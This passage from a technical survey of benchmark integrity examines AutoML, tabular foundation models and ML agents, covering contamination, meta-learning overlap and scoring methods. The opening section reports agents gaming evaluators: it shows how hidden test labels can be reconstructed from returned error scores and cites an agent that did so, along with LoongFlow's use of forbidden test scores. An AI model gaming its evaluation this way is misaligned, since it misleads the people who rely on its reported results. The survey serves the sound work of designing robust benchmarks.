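A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose an evaluator returns the exact mean squared error on $n$ hidden values $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The agent first predicts 0 for every row and gets the error $L_0$. It then predicts 1 for row $i$ and 0 for all the others, and gets $L_i$. The difference gives away the hidden value:

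$$y_i = \frac{1 - n(L_i - L_0)}{2}.$$

After $n + 1$ submissions, the agent knows every answer without learning anything about the data. If the evaluator returns a separate error for each row, the agent needs far fewer submissions. Shao and colleagues cite an EdgeBench task in which an agent used such errors to reconstruct the hidden targets over more than 400 submissions, with an inflation $G$ of 0.835.

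LoongFlow's search on MLE-bench is a less extreme case. Agents on MLE-bench are not meant to see test scores, and LoongFlow used them throughout its search, but nobody has shown that it reconstructed individual labels. The size of the resulting score inflation is unknown. Since LoongFlow's code is public, researchers could measure it by rerunning the agent under the same time limit, using validation scores as the fitness.

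Shao and colleagues found little misuse of feedback in their audit of 2,385 records of agent runs from 15 benchmarks. In the audits with complete records, they attributed 352 misleading scores to a source, 303 of them to public answers and none to interaction feedback. But many of the benchmarks, such as the SWE-bench family of software-repair tasks, grade only the finished work, so an agent has few scores to infer anything from. The result therefore provides little evidence about evolutionary search, which may request hundreds of scores.

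The totals are also uncertain because a language model judged the records. In a check against 53 hand-labelled runs, it missed nine of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two of 12 genuine ones. According to the paper's summary, exposures and reward hacking occurred in two thirds of the tasks in AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, but in several of those tasks the agent ignored the shortcut and wrote a genuine solution.

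### Harnesses that return scores during the search

A benchmark can provide the scores that evolutionary search needs while hiding the ones that determine the final result. In Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, agents work for 24 hours on each of 29 open-ended machine-learning tasks. They can submit as often as they like, and each submission returns a validation score and the time remaining. Grading runs in a separate container, and the agents have no internet access.

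Whenever a submission sets a new validation record, the harness also scores it on hidden test data. The agent never sees this score. The ranking uses the average test reward over the whole run,

$$\text{AUARC} = \sum_i \frac{r_i\,\Delta t_i}{T},$$

where $r_i$ is the test reward of the submission with the best validation score so far, $\Delta t_i$ is how long it held that position, and $T$ is the length of the run. Suppose an agent starts with a reward of 0.4 and finds a solution worth 0.6 after six hours. Its average over 24 hours is 0.55. If it finds the same solution after 18 hours, the average is only 0.45.

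The tasks use different metrics, so the harness converts each score to a common scale, on which a trivial solution usually gets 0 and a strong reference solution 0.5. For a metric with a known best value, such as accuracy, the conversion gives more credit for the same improvement near that value. If the trivial solution has an accuracy of 70% and the reference 90%, an agent that reaches 95% gets about 0.62.

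An agent with unlimited access to validation scores can still overfit the validation data. The hidden test rewards can reveal this by falling while its best validation score rises. Bespoke Labs observed such a drop in a run by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a task about speeding up text generation. The benchmark reports the gap between validation and test results for each model, but its developers warn that a gap alone does not prove overfitting, since the test data may be harder.

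Models that submitted more often did not do better. The correlation between a model's average number of submissions and its test result was −0.26, which is weak for so few models. The correlation is also across models, so it cannot show whether a given model would do worse with fewer submissions.

Another experiment gives some evidence that the agents learned more than the quirks of the validation data. Bespoke Labs condensed the lessons from earlier runs into one sentence per task and gave it to a model at the start of a much shorter run. A single sentence can describe a good method but has little room for memorised answers. On 22 tasks, the hint raised Claude Opus 5's average test reward from 0.441 to 0.547, compared with 0.592 after the full search.

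This design works because Bespoke Labs ran the agents itself. If entrants ran the harness on their own machines and could open the test container, the benchmark would have the same enforcement problem as MLE-bench.

Some agents have their own version of such a harness. *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents* describes an external evaluator for MLEvolve, an agent on the MLE-bench leaderboard. The evaluator scores every candidate under the same conditions, as AIRA2's system does. It uses quick, rough tests early in the search and more reliable ones as the search converges. The reported result comes from a single run on one competition, so it is only preliminary evidence that the method works.

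*AgentHPOBench* instead limits the number of scores the agent receives. Each of its 30 tasks starts with a working program from a research project and a baseline result. The agent sees the metrics and logs and proposes new hyperparameters, which the harness then runs. The agent can do this five times, and in the main experiments each trial uses about 10% of the original training budget. The agent cannot change the data, the split or the scoring code.

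With only five trials, there is little room for the kind of leaderboard attack that needs hundreds of scores. The harness also scores the last trial rather than the best one, so an agent can't win with a lucky result from the middle of its search. Its score for a task is

$$\frac{s - b}{a - b},$$

where $s$ is the final result, $b$ the baseline and $a$ the result reported by the original project. The harness limits this score to the range from −1 to 1.

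*AgentHPOBench* withheld trial results from only one model, Qwen3-32B, and found that feedback had helped it. Without the results, its average score fell from 0.148 to 0.052, and the share of tasks on which it beat the baseline fell from 60% to 50%. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.407, while the best conventional search method scored 0.018.

That comparison puts the conventional methods at a disadvantage. The last trial of a random search is a random draw, whereas in normal use the search would return its best result. The agents also received logs and a description of the task, which the conventional methods could not use. The metric that the agent sees after each trial also decides its score, so the benchmark measures how well an agent uses five results and does not show whether the improvement would carry over to new data.

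## Data from outside the benchmark: meta-learning, pretrained models and retrieval

A tool can have an advantage without access to test scores if it uses information from earlier datasets. Auto-sklearn, the clearest example in AMLB, comes with records of 208 OpenML datasets and pipelines that worked well on each. For a new dataset, it calculates 38 descriptive numbers called meta-features, such as the number of rows and classes. It then finds the 25 stored datasets with the most similar values and tries their best pipelines first.

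In the *churn* example, where each candidate takes 90 seconds, these 25 pipelines would use 37.5 minutes of the hour. The package's own search would then have time for only 15 more candidates. The lookup is useful if pipelines that suit similar tables also suit *churn*.

But if *churn* is among the 208, its closest match is its own record. The package then starts with the pipeline that did best on *churn* in earlier experiments, and those experiments may have used the rows that AMLB now holds back for testing.

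The first version of AMLB marked the eight of its 39 datasets that auto-sklearn had used for meta-learning. Gijsbers and colleagues called this overlap an unfair advantage but left the solution for later. In their published scores, auto-sklearn beat H2O AutoML on three of these eight datasets and on seven of the other 31. At the rate for the other 31, it would have won on about two of the eight, so the overlap might have gained it one win. With so few datasets, this difference could easily be chance.

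Auto-sklearn can exclude datasets from the lookup by name, and Gijsbers and colleagues used this option in the later study to remove the original 39 datasets. But AMLB now has 104 tasks, so at least 65 were not on that list and could still be in the lookup. Excluding by name also fails if OpenML holds a second copy of the data under a different name.

### Why one dataset cannot be removed from Auto-sklearn 2

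Auto-sklearn 2 replaced the lookup with a portfolio, a fixed list of pipelines that it tries on every new dataset. Its developers built the list from results on hundreds of datasets by greedy forward selection. At each step, this method adds the pipeline that most reduces the total error when every dataset uses the best pipeline on the list so far:

$$p_{\text{next}} = \arg\min_{p} \sum_{d} \min\big(e_d(P),\, e_d(p)\big)$$

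Here $e_d(p)$ is the error of pipeline $p$ on dataset $d$, and $e_d(P)$ is the lowest error of any pipeline already in the portfolio $P$. An invented example with three pipelines and three datasets shows how a single dataset can affect the result.

| Pipeline | Error on *churn* | Error on dataset 2 | Error on dataset 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
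| C | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

C has the lowest total error, so it is chosen first. Adding A would reduce the total from 0.57 to 0.49, and adding B would reduce it to 0.50, so a portfolio of two contains C and A. Without *churn*, C is still chosen first, but B is the better addition. A is in the portfolio only because it works well on *churn*, so including it would give Auto-sklearn 2 an advantage if AMLB tested the package on *churn*. Deleting the name "churn" from the finished package would change nothing, because the package stores only the list of pipelines.

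Auto-sklearn 2 also has a meta-model, trained on the same kind of earlier results, which predicts how the package should validate its candidates and divide its time among them. A single dataset can't be removed from this meta-model either. Gijsbers and colleagues therefore consider the package's results "likely optimistic" and left it out of their main rankings. They did include it in the Bradley-Terry tree for classification, where it performed about as well as AutoGluon on the 32 smaller datasets with relatively few columns. Readers can't tell how much of that performance comes from the overlap.

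### What a clean test would cost

For a clean test on *churn*, researchers would have to do the following:

1. Remove the results on *churn* and on any copies of it.
2. Remove pipelines that the developers found by tuning on *churn*.
3. Select the portfolio again.
4. Train the meta-model again, using runs with the new portfolio.
5. Test the rebuilt package on *churn*.

They would need to repeat this for each of AMLB's 71 classification tasks. (Auto-sklearn 2 does not support regression.) The third step takes little compute if the developers still have the table of errors, but the fourth may need new runs. Suppose the fourth step takes a ten-minute run on each of 200 datasets under each of four strategies. One rebuild then takes 133 hours and all 71 take about 9,500 hours, whereas testing a package on these tasks with a one-hour limit takes 710 hours. Gijsbers and colleagues judged such retraining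 infeasible.

Rebuilding the package once without any of the 71 tasks would take far less computation. But the rebuilt package would have learned from less data than the version people use, so the test might underestimate that version's performance.

Developers can avoid the problem by keeping the two sets of data apart from the start. *AutoML Benchmark Training Datasets* (Feurer, 2022), published in April 2022 as OpenML suite 293, serves this purpose. It contains tasks that complement AMLB, which developers can use to train meta-learning systems. If several packages learned from this suite alone, a comparison would also show which of them makes the best use of the same data.

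The suite depends on developers' cooperation, because AMLB treats packages as black boxes and can't check what data was used to build them. It also doesn't help with packages that have already learned from other data. A training set that is separate from one version of a benchmark may also overlap with the next. Auto-sklearn 2's developers tested it on the 39 datasets in AMLB's first version, but AMLB later added many more. This probably explains why Auto-sklearn 2's training data overlaps with the benchmark even though its developers had planned for a separate test set.

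### TabPFN and synthetic tables

TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data that Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes meta-learning much further. Instead of choosing pipelines, it learns from other tables how to make predictions in general. Its original version learned only from artificial tables. Pretraining repeats these steps millions of times:

1. A program draws random rules for a table. For example, the second column might depend on the first plus some noise, and the label on the second and third.
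2. The program uses these rules to generate a table of, say, 1,000 rows.
3. The network receives 800 rows with labels and 200 without, and predicts the missing labels.
4. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to improve such predictions.

The network therefore minimises the average log loss over all the tables that the program can generate,

$$\mathbb{E}_{D \sim p}\big[-\ln q_\theta(y \mid x, D_{\text{train}})\big],$$

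where $p$ is the distribution of artificial tables, $D_{\text{train}}$ the labelled rows of one table, and $q_\theta$ the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the true label $y$ of a row $x$. The best possible network would consider every set of rules that could have produced the labelled rows, weight each by how plausible it is, and average their predictions.

To predict who leaves in the *churn* task, TabPFN takes the 4,500 labelled customers and the 500 test customers as one input and returns a probability for each test customer. It does no search and does not update its weights, so a prediction can take seconds. The computationally intensive pretraining happened beforehand, outside the time limit.

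A network trained only on artificial tables can't have seen the test rows. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), which uses lending data to compare models pretrained on many tables, therefore treats direct overlap as impossible for such networks. But developers can still adapt the program that generates the tables after seeing how their network does on public benchmarks. The same slow tuning affects ordinary AutoML packages on AMLB.

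### Pretraining on real tables

Artificial tables may lack patterns that are common in real ones, so some developers add real data. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) continued training TabPFN's second version on real tables, including large ones from OpenML and Kaggle, and tested the result on 29 AMLB datasets, which TabPFN's developers had also used for testing. Training on real tables brought back the risk that the training data would overlap with the test data.

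Each of the 29 datasets has at most 10,000 rows, so the researchers trained only on tables with more than that. This rules out exact copies, but a small dataset can be a sample from a larger one, so they also compared column names to find tables with the same structure. This would catch most samples, though not those with renamed columns.

Benchmark tables are hard to keep out of larger training collections. *FlexTab* (2026) presents a model trained on about 300,000 tables. Its developers searched these for rows that exactly matched rows in their 158 evaluation tables, ignoring column names and column order. They found matches for eight of the evaluation tables (5%), four of which belong to TabArena.

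Exact matching misses a copy if somebody has rounded the numbers or recoded the categories, so the team also used a neural network called Armadillo to estimate the overlap between tables. The median estimate was about 14%, and almost every evaluation table had at least one match in the training data with an estimated overlap above 50%. These estimates are weaker evidence than a matching row, because unrelated tables can share common values such as "yes", "no" and small whole numbers. The true number of contaminated datasets is probably between eight and nearly all of them, which is too wide a range to be very useful.

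Overlap between training and test data does not always help a model. The copy in the training data may lack the target column, as *FlexTab* found for one dataset from another benchmark. In the credit comparison, two of the models had learned at least partly from real data, and one of these had two of the test datasets in its training data. It came fifth of the nine pretrained models on both, which was also its median position across the benchmark. This suggests that the overlap gave it no large advantage. But two datasets are too few to rule out a smaller advantage, and the model might have come sixth or seventh without the overlap.

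### How TabArena treats pretrained models

TabArena included three pretrained models at launch. It labels them as a separate type, alongside tree-based models, ordinary neural networks and baselines, so readers can see which entries had already learned from data outside the benchmark.

| Model | Pretraining data | Tasks | Most training rows | Tuned in TabArena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFNv2 | Artificial tables | Classification with up to ten classes, regression | 10,000 | Yes |
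| TabICL | Artificial tables | Classification | 100,000 | No |
| TabDPT | Real tables | Classification, regression | No set limit | No |

TabPFNv2 and TabICL also accept no more than 500 columns. Erickson and colleagues ran each model only on datasets within its limits. They also dropped the usual eight-fold procedure for these models' final predictions and instead gave the models all the training and validation rows together, as the developers of TabPFN and TabICL recommend.

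TabPFNv2 beat similar models by a large margin on the 33 datasets it can handle, and it also beat AutoGluon when several tuned configurations were combined. These results are more informative than its 11th place on the full leaderboard, which includes datasets it could not run on. TabPFNv2 learned from artificial tables, so it cannot have done well by memorising rows from the benchmark.

The same is not certain for TabDPT or for later entries that have learned from real data. The main text of the TabArena paper describes no check for overlap between a model's pretraining data and the 51 datasets. Readers can take a label such as "pretrained" as a warning, but a note on each contaminated dataset would let them recalculate the ranking without it. This would be easy with four affected datasets out of 51.

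Some of the people who set TabArena's rules disclose an interest in these models. Lennart Purucker and Frank Hutter helped to develop TabPFNv2, and David Holzmüller helped to develop TabICL. Their knowledge probably helps TabArena run the models properly, but their interest is a good reason for outsiders to check for overlap.

### Language models that know the table

Language models learn from web pages and code repositories, where popular datasets appear many times. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reproduced many well-known tables word for word. The 2026 paper reviewed papers on language models for tabular data and found only one, on Tabula-8B, that explicitly examined contamination. Another model, UniPredict, was tested on 169 Kaggle datasets, including several versions of the *Titanic* passenger list, without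 any discussion of contamination.

According to the same review, contamination matters most when a table has meaningful column names or categories. A model can connect "passenger class" and "survived" with text in its training data, but it gets little from columns called "V1" and "V2". Hiding the names would reduce this advantage, but would also stop the model from using legitimate knowledge, such as the fact that older patients have a higher risk of many diseases.

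Asking a model to recite rows is a crude test of whether it has seen a dataset. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) points out that a model can gain from having seen a dataset even if it can't repeat any of it. The paper instead uses two kinds of multiple-choice question about each dataset, which revealed differences between models and datasets that the recitation tests had missed.

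### MLE-bench's tests for memory and plagiarism

An agent on MLE-bench often benefits more from having memorised a competition's winning method than from having memorised its data. Kaggle winners usually describe their methods in public posts, and many publish their code. An agent that has memorised which network won a competition can skip much of the search for a good model.

Chan and colleagues ran two tests for this in 2024. In the first, they measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition. For every token in a text, a language model gives a probability based on the tokens before it, and these probabilities tend to be higher for texts from its training data. Familiarity is their average,

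$$F = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

for a text with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$. The team calculated it for each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. GPT-4o did not do better in the competitions it was more familiar with.

In the second test, they rewrote all 75 competition descriptions, removing the names and every reference to Kaggle. The agent AIDE won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the new ones. The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the true difference could be about two points in either direction, which is large relative to a medal rate of 8.5%. An agent might also have recognised some competitions from the data.

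Other observations from the same study suggest that models had memorised material from Kaggle. GPT-4's base model could continue the *Titanic* table for several rows after seeing the first few. The team also had to abandon testing Gemini 1.5 Pro because its provider kept blocking the model's output as recitation. They concluded that contamination had little effect on their results, but did not guarantee the same for later models. This caution was sensible because stronger agents could benefit much more from the same memorised material. GPT-4o rarely won medals, and a weak agent may fail to carry out a winning method even if it has memorised it. The leading agents of 2026 win medals in more than half of the competitions.

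MLE-bench also prohibits direct copying. The agent's predictions must come from a model it has built, not from labels it remembers, and it may not look at solutions online. A language model checks the agent's logs for violations. A program called Dolos compares the agent's code with the top 50 public notebooks for the competition, and similarity above 60% leads to disqualification and a review. Chan and colleagues found no plagiarism in their medal-winning submissions.

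Chen and colleagues applied both checks to the medal-winning submissions of their agent MARS. They found no violations in the logs and no similarity above 60%, and the similarity scores resembled those of AIRA-dojo. This is good evidence that MARS did not copy whole notebooks, but the test becomes weaker as programs get longer. MARS's best programs average about 1,100 lines. If the similarity score counts the shared lines in both files and divides by the files' combined length, an agent could copy an entire 300-line notebook into such a program and score only 43%. Comparing code also cannot detect a remembered strategy that the agent implements in its own way.

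### Competitions newer than the model

Au and colleagues chose nine tasks intended to be newer than their language model. AIDE reached the top 10% of the human leaderboard in 22 of 90 runs on these tasks, which shows that agents can do well without memorised solutions, if the dates are right. But not all nine tasks are as new as intended, as the *Spaceship Titanic* example shows. Kaggle also usually generates the tables for its practice series from older public datasets, so even a competition from 2025 can present a familiar problem.

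The study's main result doesn't depend on the dates. Au and colleagues gave AIDE a shared record of errors and fixes to stop it repeating mistakes, and the number of runs in the top 10% rose from 22 to 38. Both versions used the same language model, so memorised training data alone can't explain the improvement, although it might have helped the improved agent more. Researchers comparing agent designs can avoid most of the contamination problem by using one language model throughout, even on old competitions.

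Comparing language models is harder. The agents in the study by Kulibaba and colleagues did much worse in recent competitions than in old ones, but the recent ones were also more difficult. A cleaner test would use two models from the same family and a competition that closed after the older model's training data ended but before the newer one's did. Suppose the older model beats 30% of human entrants and the newer one beats 40% in competitions that neither could have seen. If the older model still beats 30% but the newer one beats 55% in the competition that only the newer one could have seen, the extra 15 points are a sign of contamination. Researchers would need many such competitions, since results in a single one vary a lot.

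### Agents that search the web or keep notes

Some agents search the web for methods instead of relying only on their language model, which might choose one that is several years out of date. MLE-STAR, an agent from Google, starts by searching for models that suit the task, much as a human data scientist would, and uses example code for them in its first solution. It then tests which part of the program matters most and improves that part.

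On old competitions, the same search can lead to a published solution. An agent that searches for the best dog-breed classifier while working on Kaggle's dog-breed competition may find a medal-winning notebook. MLE-bench forbids agents from viewing solutions, but it does not forbid all internet use. It asks developers to report whether their agent had internet access and whether its instructions contained whole or partial solutions to Kaggle competitions. If the agent had web access, its developers would have to check every page it opened or block the pages about the competition. Running the agent offline is simpler, but it removes a large part of what MLE-STAR does.

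Stored advice raises a similar problem, even without a network connection. According to Chen and colleagues, ML-Master 2.0 keeps scripts, facts and strategies in a layered memory. Notes from the current run are harmless because the agent worked them out within its time limit. However, ML-Master 2.0 is also designed to carry lessons from one task to another. A lesson such as "for small image datasets, start with a pretrained network" is meta-learning written as text, and it raises the same question as auto-sklearn's lookup. If the earlier tasks include the test competition or a close relative, the agent starts with part of the solution.

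MARS, by contrast, collects its lessons during the run. After each experiment, it compares the new program with its best one so far and records what made the difference. About 66% of its solutions used an earlier lesson, and 63% of the lessons it used came from a different branch of the search. Performance dropped sharply when Chen and colleagues removed the memory. An agent can gain a lot from notes that contain no outside data, so a rule against all memory would be too broad. A harness could instead require an empty memory at the start of each competition, or require developers to publish the stored advice so that others can check it for solutions.

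### Tools that look for more data

Some tools exist to add outside data. Upgini, for example, offers feature enrichment, which adds columns from other sources to a user's table. If a company's customer table contains postcodes and dates, such a service can add local incomes, weather or public holidays. It then keeps the new columns that improve the predictions.

METAM, a research system for data discovery, works with a collection of tables, such as a city's open data. The user provides a table, a task and a measure of success. METAM finds tables that it can join to the user's, tries adding columns from them, and uses the measured improvement to decide what to try next. In symbols, it looks for a small set of additions $S$ from a collection $R$ that makes

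$$u(D \bowtie S), \quad S \subseteq R$$

large, where $D$ is the original table, $\bowtie$ means joining tables, and $u$ is the measure of success.

AMLB gives every tool a fixed table and no other tables to join to it. METAM can therefore only return the original table, and the score depends entirely on the model trained on it. An enrichment service could connect to its own catalogue during the run, but many public benchmark tables no longer contain the postcodes, names or exact dates it needs to match rows.

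Upgini publishes a leaderboard that takes MLE-bench results for the tabular competitions and ranks agents by a normalised score instead of medals. The set-up is the same as in MLE-bench, so the leaderboard doesn't measure how much enrichment with external data helps.

A fair test of these tools would need more than a larger table. Searching thousands of outside columns causes selection bias, because some will match the labels by chance. With 4,500 training rows, the correlation between a random column and the label has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{4500}$, or 0.015. By the formula for the best of many noisy scores, the best of 10,000 random columns would reach a correlation of about

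$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 10{,}000}{4{,}500}} \approx 0.064.$$

That is small enough for a careful tool to reject. With only 100 rows, the result would be 0.43, which would look like a valuable discovery.

Outside data can also reveal the answer. A table of closed accounts would predict perfectly which customers left, but the company wouldn't have had it when it needed the prediction. The harness would therefore need a record of when each outside value became available. Giving every tool the same dated collection to search could show which one searches best, but it would reveal little about a commercial service whose main advantage is a better catalogue.

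### Should prior knowledge count?

Researchers who compare algorithms have good reason to exclude outside knowledge. Auto-sklearn's lookup makes it even harder to tell whether its search method is better than TPOT's. Researchers can rerun auto-sklearn without the lookup, but they can't remove the pretraining from a network like TabPFN, because the network is useless without it.

The argument for including meta-learning is that users get it with the package. Auto-sklearn, for example, comes with its lookup, and AMLB deliberately runs packages much as people use them. Every package also draws on some experience with earlier data. AutoGluon has a predetermined set of models, H2O AutoML starts with configurations its developers selected, and LightAutoML uses expert rules. A developer who tries hundreds of settings on public datasets and makes the best one the default has done by hand what Auto-sklearn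 2 does with a program. A ban on meta-learning would penalise the developers who automated this work and documented it.

Separating knowledge that would help on a new table from knowledge of the test data resolves much of the disagreement. A company's own customer table is unlikely to be in any lookup or public training collection, so only the first kind of knowledge helps the company. Suppose a package has an AUC of 0.900 on *churn* without its lookup, 0.915 with a lookup that excludes *churn*, and 0.925 with the full lookup. The first score is the right one for comparing search algorithms, and the second is the best estimate of what the company will get. The third suits neither purpose, but a harness reports it if it runs the package as supplied.

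## Tools that do not fit the interface: closed services, shared-weight search and interactive systems

A harness's interface defines what it gives a tool and what the tool must return. AMLB requires only predictions, so the integration code for each package is under 250 lines, and the current packages span four programming languages. Other benchmarks require something more specific, such as a network that appears in a table of stored results, or the probability of every possible answer. A tool that cannot supply the required output gets no score, even if it performs well.

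### Closed and commercial services

A commercial AutoML service could use AMLB's interface through a script that uploads the training rows to the vendor, waits for a model and downloads the predictions. But Gijsbers and colleagues considered only open-source packages for their published comparison. This fits their aim that anyone should be able to recreate a run with the exact version of the package.

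A fixed version is especially useful when something goes wrong. When a bug crashed one AutoGluon configuration, for example, Gijsbers and colleagues could test the repaired release, confirm that it performed much like a related configuration, and use the related configuration's scores in place of the missing ones. With a commercial service, the vendor decides when to change the software. If a score rose between two runs, outsiders could not tell whether the cause was an update, a faster machine or chance, and they could not rerun the old version to check. AMLB also could not limit the vendor's servers to eight cores.

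*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developers of the first Llama models had to copy the scores of two closed language models, PaLM and Chinchilla, from those models' own reports. Nobody outside the companies that built the two models could run them under Llama's test conditions. For models that outsiders can use, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) recommends publishing the exact model identifier and the time of the run. Readers then know what produced a score, but they cannot repeat the test once the company withdraws the model.

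Because of the open-source rule, a company cannot use AMLB's rankings to find out whether a paid service is better than AutoGluon, which is free. It would have to rely on the vendor's figures or run its own test. Gijsbers and colleagues let users add tools and datasets to AMLB's software privately, so the company could compare the service with AutoGluon on its own customer table, which may be more useful to it than a public ranking.

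Open-source packages can also be excluded. Besides the packages that need a GPU, Gijsbers and colleagues left out ML-Plan, mlr3automl and ML.NET because of technical problems. They dropped Auto-WEKA because it performed poorly in 2019 and had not been updated since, and autoxgboost because its developers opted out.

### Looking up networks in a table

Architecture search takes a lot of computation because the usual way to score a network is to train it. For *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) did the training in advance. They trained about 423,000 small image-recognition networks separately on CIFAR-10, using the same recipe. The networks differ only in a repeated building block, which has up to seven nodes and nine connections. Each inner node performs one of three operations. They trained each network three times at each of four training lengths, from 4 to 108 passes through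 the data (epochs). The five million runs took more than 100 years of computing time on Google's TPU chips.

A search method can now run on a laptop:

1. The method proposes a network and a training length.
2. The table returns the validation accuracy and training time from one of the three runs, picked at random.
3. The benchmark adds that training time to a simulated clock.
4. When the clock reaches the limit, the benchmark looks up the test accuracy of the network with the best validation accuracy.

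Ying and colleagues ran each search method 500 times in this way. Without the table, those runs would have taken more than 900 TPU years.

The table cannot serve methods that train many networks at once with shared weights. Suppose a node could be a large convolution, a small convolution or a pooling step. An ordinary search would train three networks to compare them. DARTS, a well-known shared-weight method, trains one large network that contains all three operations and mixes their outputs:

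$$x = \sum_{o} \frac{e^{\beta_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\beta_{o'}}}\; o(I)$$

Here $I$ is the input to the node, $o(I)$ is the output of operation $o$, and $\beta_o$ is a number that training adjusts along with the network's ordinary weights. If the three values of $\beta$ are 1.5, 0.5 and 0, the mixture is 63% large convolution, 23% small convolution and 14% pooling. The whole search takes about as much computation as training a single network.

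NAS-Bench-101 has no entry for such a mixture. It stores accuracies, training times and network sizes, but DARTS has to compute how a small change in each $\beta$ would affect the error. Ying and colleagues therefore left out shared-weight methods. They also left out network morphisms, which modify a trained network and then continue training it, because every network in the table was trained from scratch.

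*NAS-Bench-1Shot1* (Zela, Siems and Hutter, 2020) includes shared-weight methods by using the table only to evaluate their results. The method trains its large network as usual. After each epoch, the benchmark picks the operation with the highest $\beta$ at every node (the large convolution in the example) and keeps the strongest connections. It then looks up the resulting network in NAS-Bench-101.

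This works only if the resulting network is in the table, so Zela and colleagues had to restrict the search by fixing the number of connections into each node, for a total of nine. This gave them three search spaces with 6,240, 29,160 and 363,648 networks. Removing duplicates and networks with unused nodes reduces the largest to 55,854, about 13% of the table. They also had to fix the width of some internal layers, which in NAS-Bench-101 depends on the connections, and they used a narrower network during the search to save time. The network that a method trains therefore differs slightly from the one used to score it.

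Zela and colleagues ranked the candidate networks by their error with shared weights and found that, for four of the five methods, this agreed poorly with their ranking in the table, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.3. This is a serious weakness. Two of the five methods use the shared weights to choose their final network, and they mostly chose poor ones. However, after Zela and colleagues tuned their settings, DARTS and two related methods typically beat conventional searches in the same simulated time. That time combines hours of search on graphics processors with training times recorded on TPUs, so small differences in speed mean little.

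With this repair, researchers also lose part of the table's advantage, because they still have to train the shared network. One search took 1.5 to 11 hours on a graphics card, and Zela and colleagues usually repeated it only six times.

*NAS-Bench-201* (2020) used more compute to build a new table that suits almost any search method. Its building block has four nodes and six possible connections, each with five options, including no connection. This gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ networks, and a shared network can be reduced to any of them by choosing one option per connection. The table is much smaller than NAS-Bench-101's but covers three image datasets instead of one. Researchers still use both tables, and *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), a paper on Bayesian optimisation, describes them among its benchmark problems.

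### Scoring language models by probability

Biderman and colleagues develop the lm-evaluation-harness at EleutherAI, a research group. In many of its multiple-choice tests, the language model never writes an answer. The harness instead calculates how probable the model considers each option. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, write this score as

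$$\ell_i = \sum_j \log P(a_i^j \mid x,\, a_i^{<j}),$$

where $x$ is the question, $a_i^j$ is token $j$ of option $i$, and $a_i^{<j}$ stands for the tokens before it. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer.

Suppose the question is about the capital of Australia, and the scores are −5 for "Perth" and −6 for "Canberra". The harness would record "Perth". Longer answers tend to get lower scores because every extra token reduces the total, so some tests divide each score by the answer's number of characters. "Perth" then gets −1 and "Canberra" −0.75, so the harness records "Canberra", which is correct.

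A service that returns only text cannot take such a test.

| How the harness scores an answer | What the service must return |
| --- | --- |
| Compares the full text of each option | The probability of every token in a text that the harness supplies |
| Compares the letters A to D | The probabilities of four possible next tokens |
| Reads the answer that the model writes | Text |

Some services give probabilities for only some tokens. According to *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, OpenAI's service for GPT-4o gave the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens. These were enough to compare answer letters, but would not be enough for a harness to score arbitrary text. Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and two reasoning models gave no probabilities.

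The usual solution is to let the model write an answer and have a program find the chosen option in the text. Berriche and colleagues compared this method with scoring by probability on RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 cybersecurity questions. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by probability and 45.7% by its written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%, so which model ranks higher depends on the method. These are extreme cases, since the median gap between the two methods across eight models was only 2.8 points. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 because their services did not provide the probabilities.

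A leaderboard that used probabilities for open models and written answers for closed ones could therefore be wrong by tens of points for a single model. Using written answers for every model avoids the mismatch, but the score then depends on how the program extracts the final answer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer 1,319 mathematics problems once, then used three rules to extract the final number from the same answers. The score ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

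Technical limits can cause even larger errors. SecEval, a cybersecurity benchmark in Berriche and colleagues' audit, allowed only five tokens per answer, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The harness searched the error messages for answer letters, found a few by accident and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

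Some harnesses use a second language model to read the answers. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) instructs this model to extract the final choice without solving the question, and reports how often the choice was clear, which helps readers distinguish wrong answers from unreadable ones. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) prefers probabilities because they do not require extracting an answer from text and do not vary with random sampling during generation.

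Probabilities are easier to reproduce, but they also depend on the set-up. On a set of school science questions, Biderman and colleagues found that the older model GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% when the harness compared full answers and 26.5% when it compared letters. Guessing would give about 25%. Qian and colleagues ranked six small Norwegian models with two probability-based set-ups that differed in several choices, including whether to compare full answers or letters. The two rankings put 12 of the 15 pairs of models in opposite order, a rank correlation of −0.6.

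In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested 51 open models and found that accuracy under ordinary probability scoring improved with model size in much the same way as accuracy on written answers. But when they turned each option into a separate statement and compared the statements' probabilities, accuracy rose far more slowly with size. Switching to written answers therefore probably preserves the broad trend for ordinary multiple-choice tests, but it can't replace measuring the probabilities themselves.

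### Tools that expect a person

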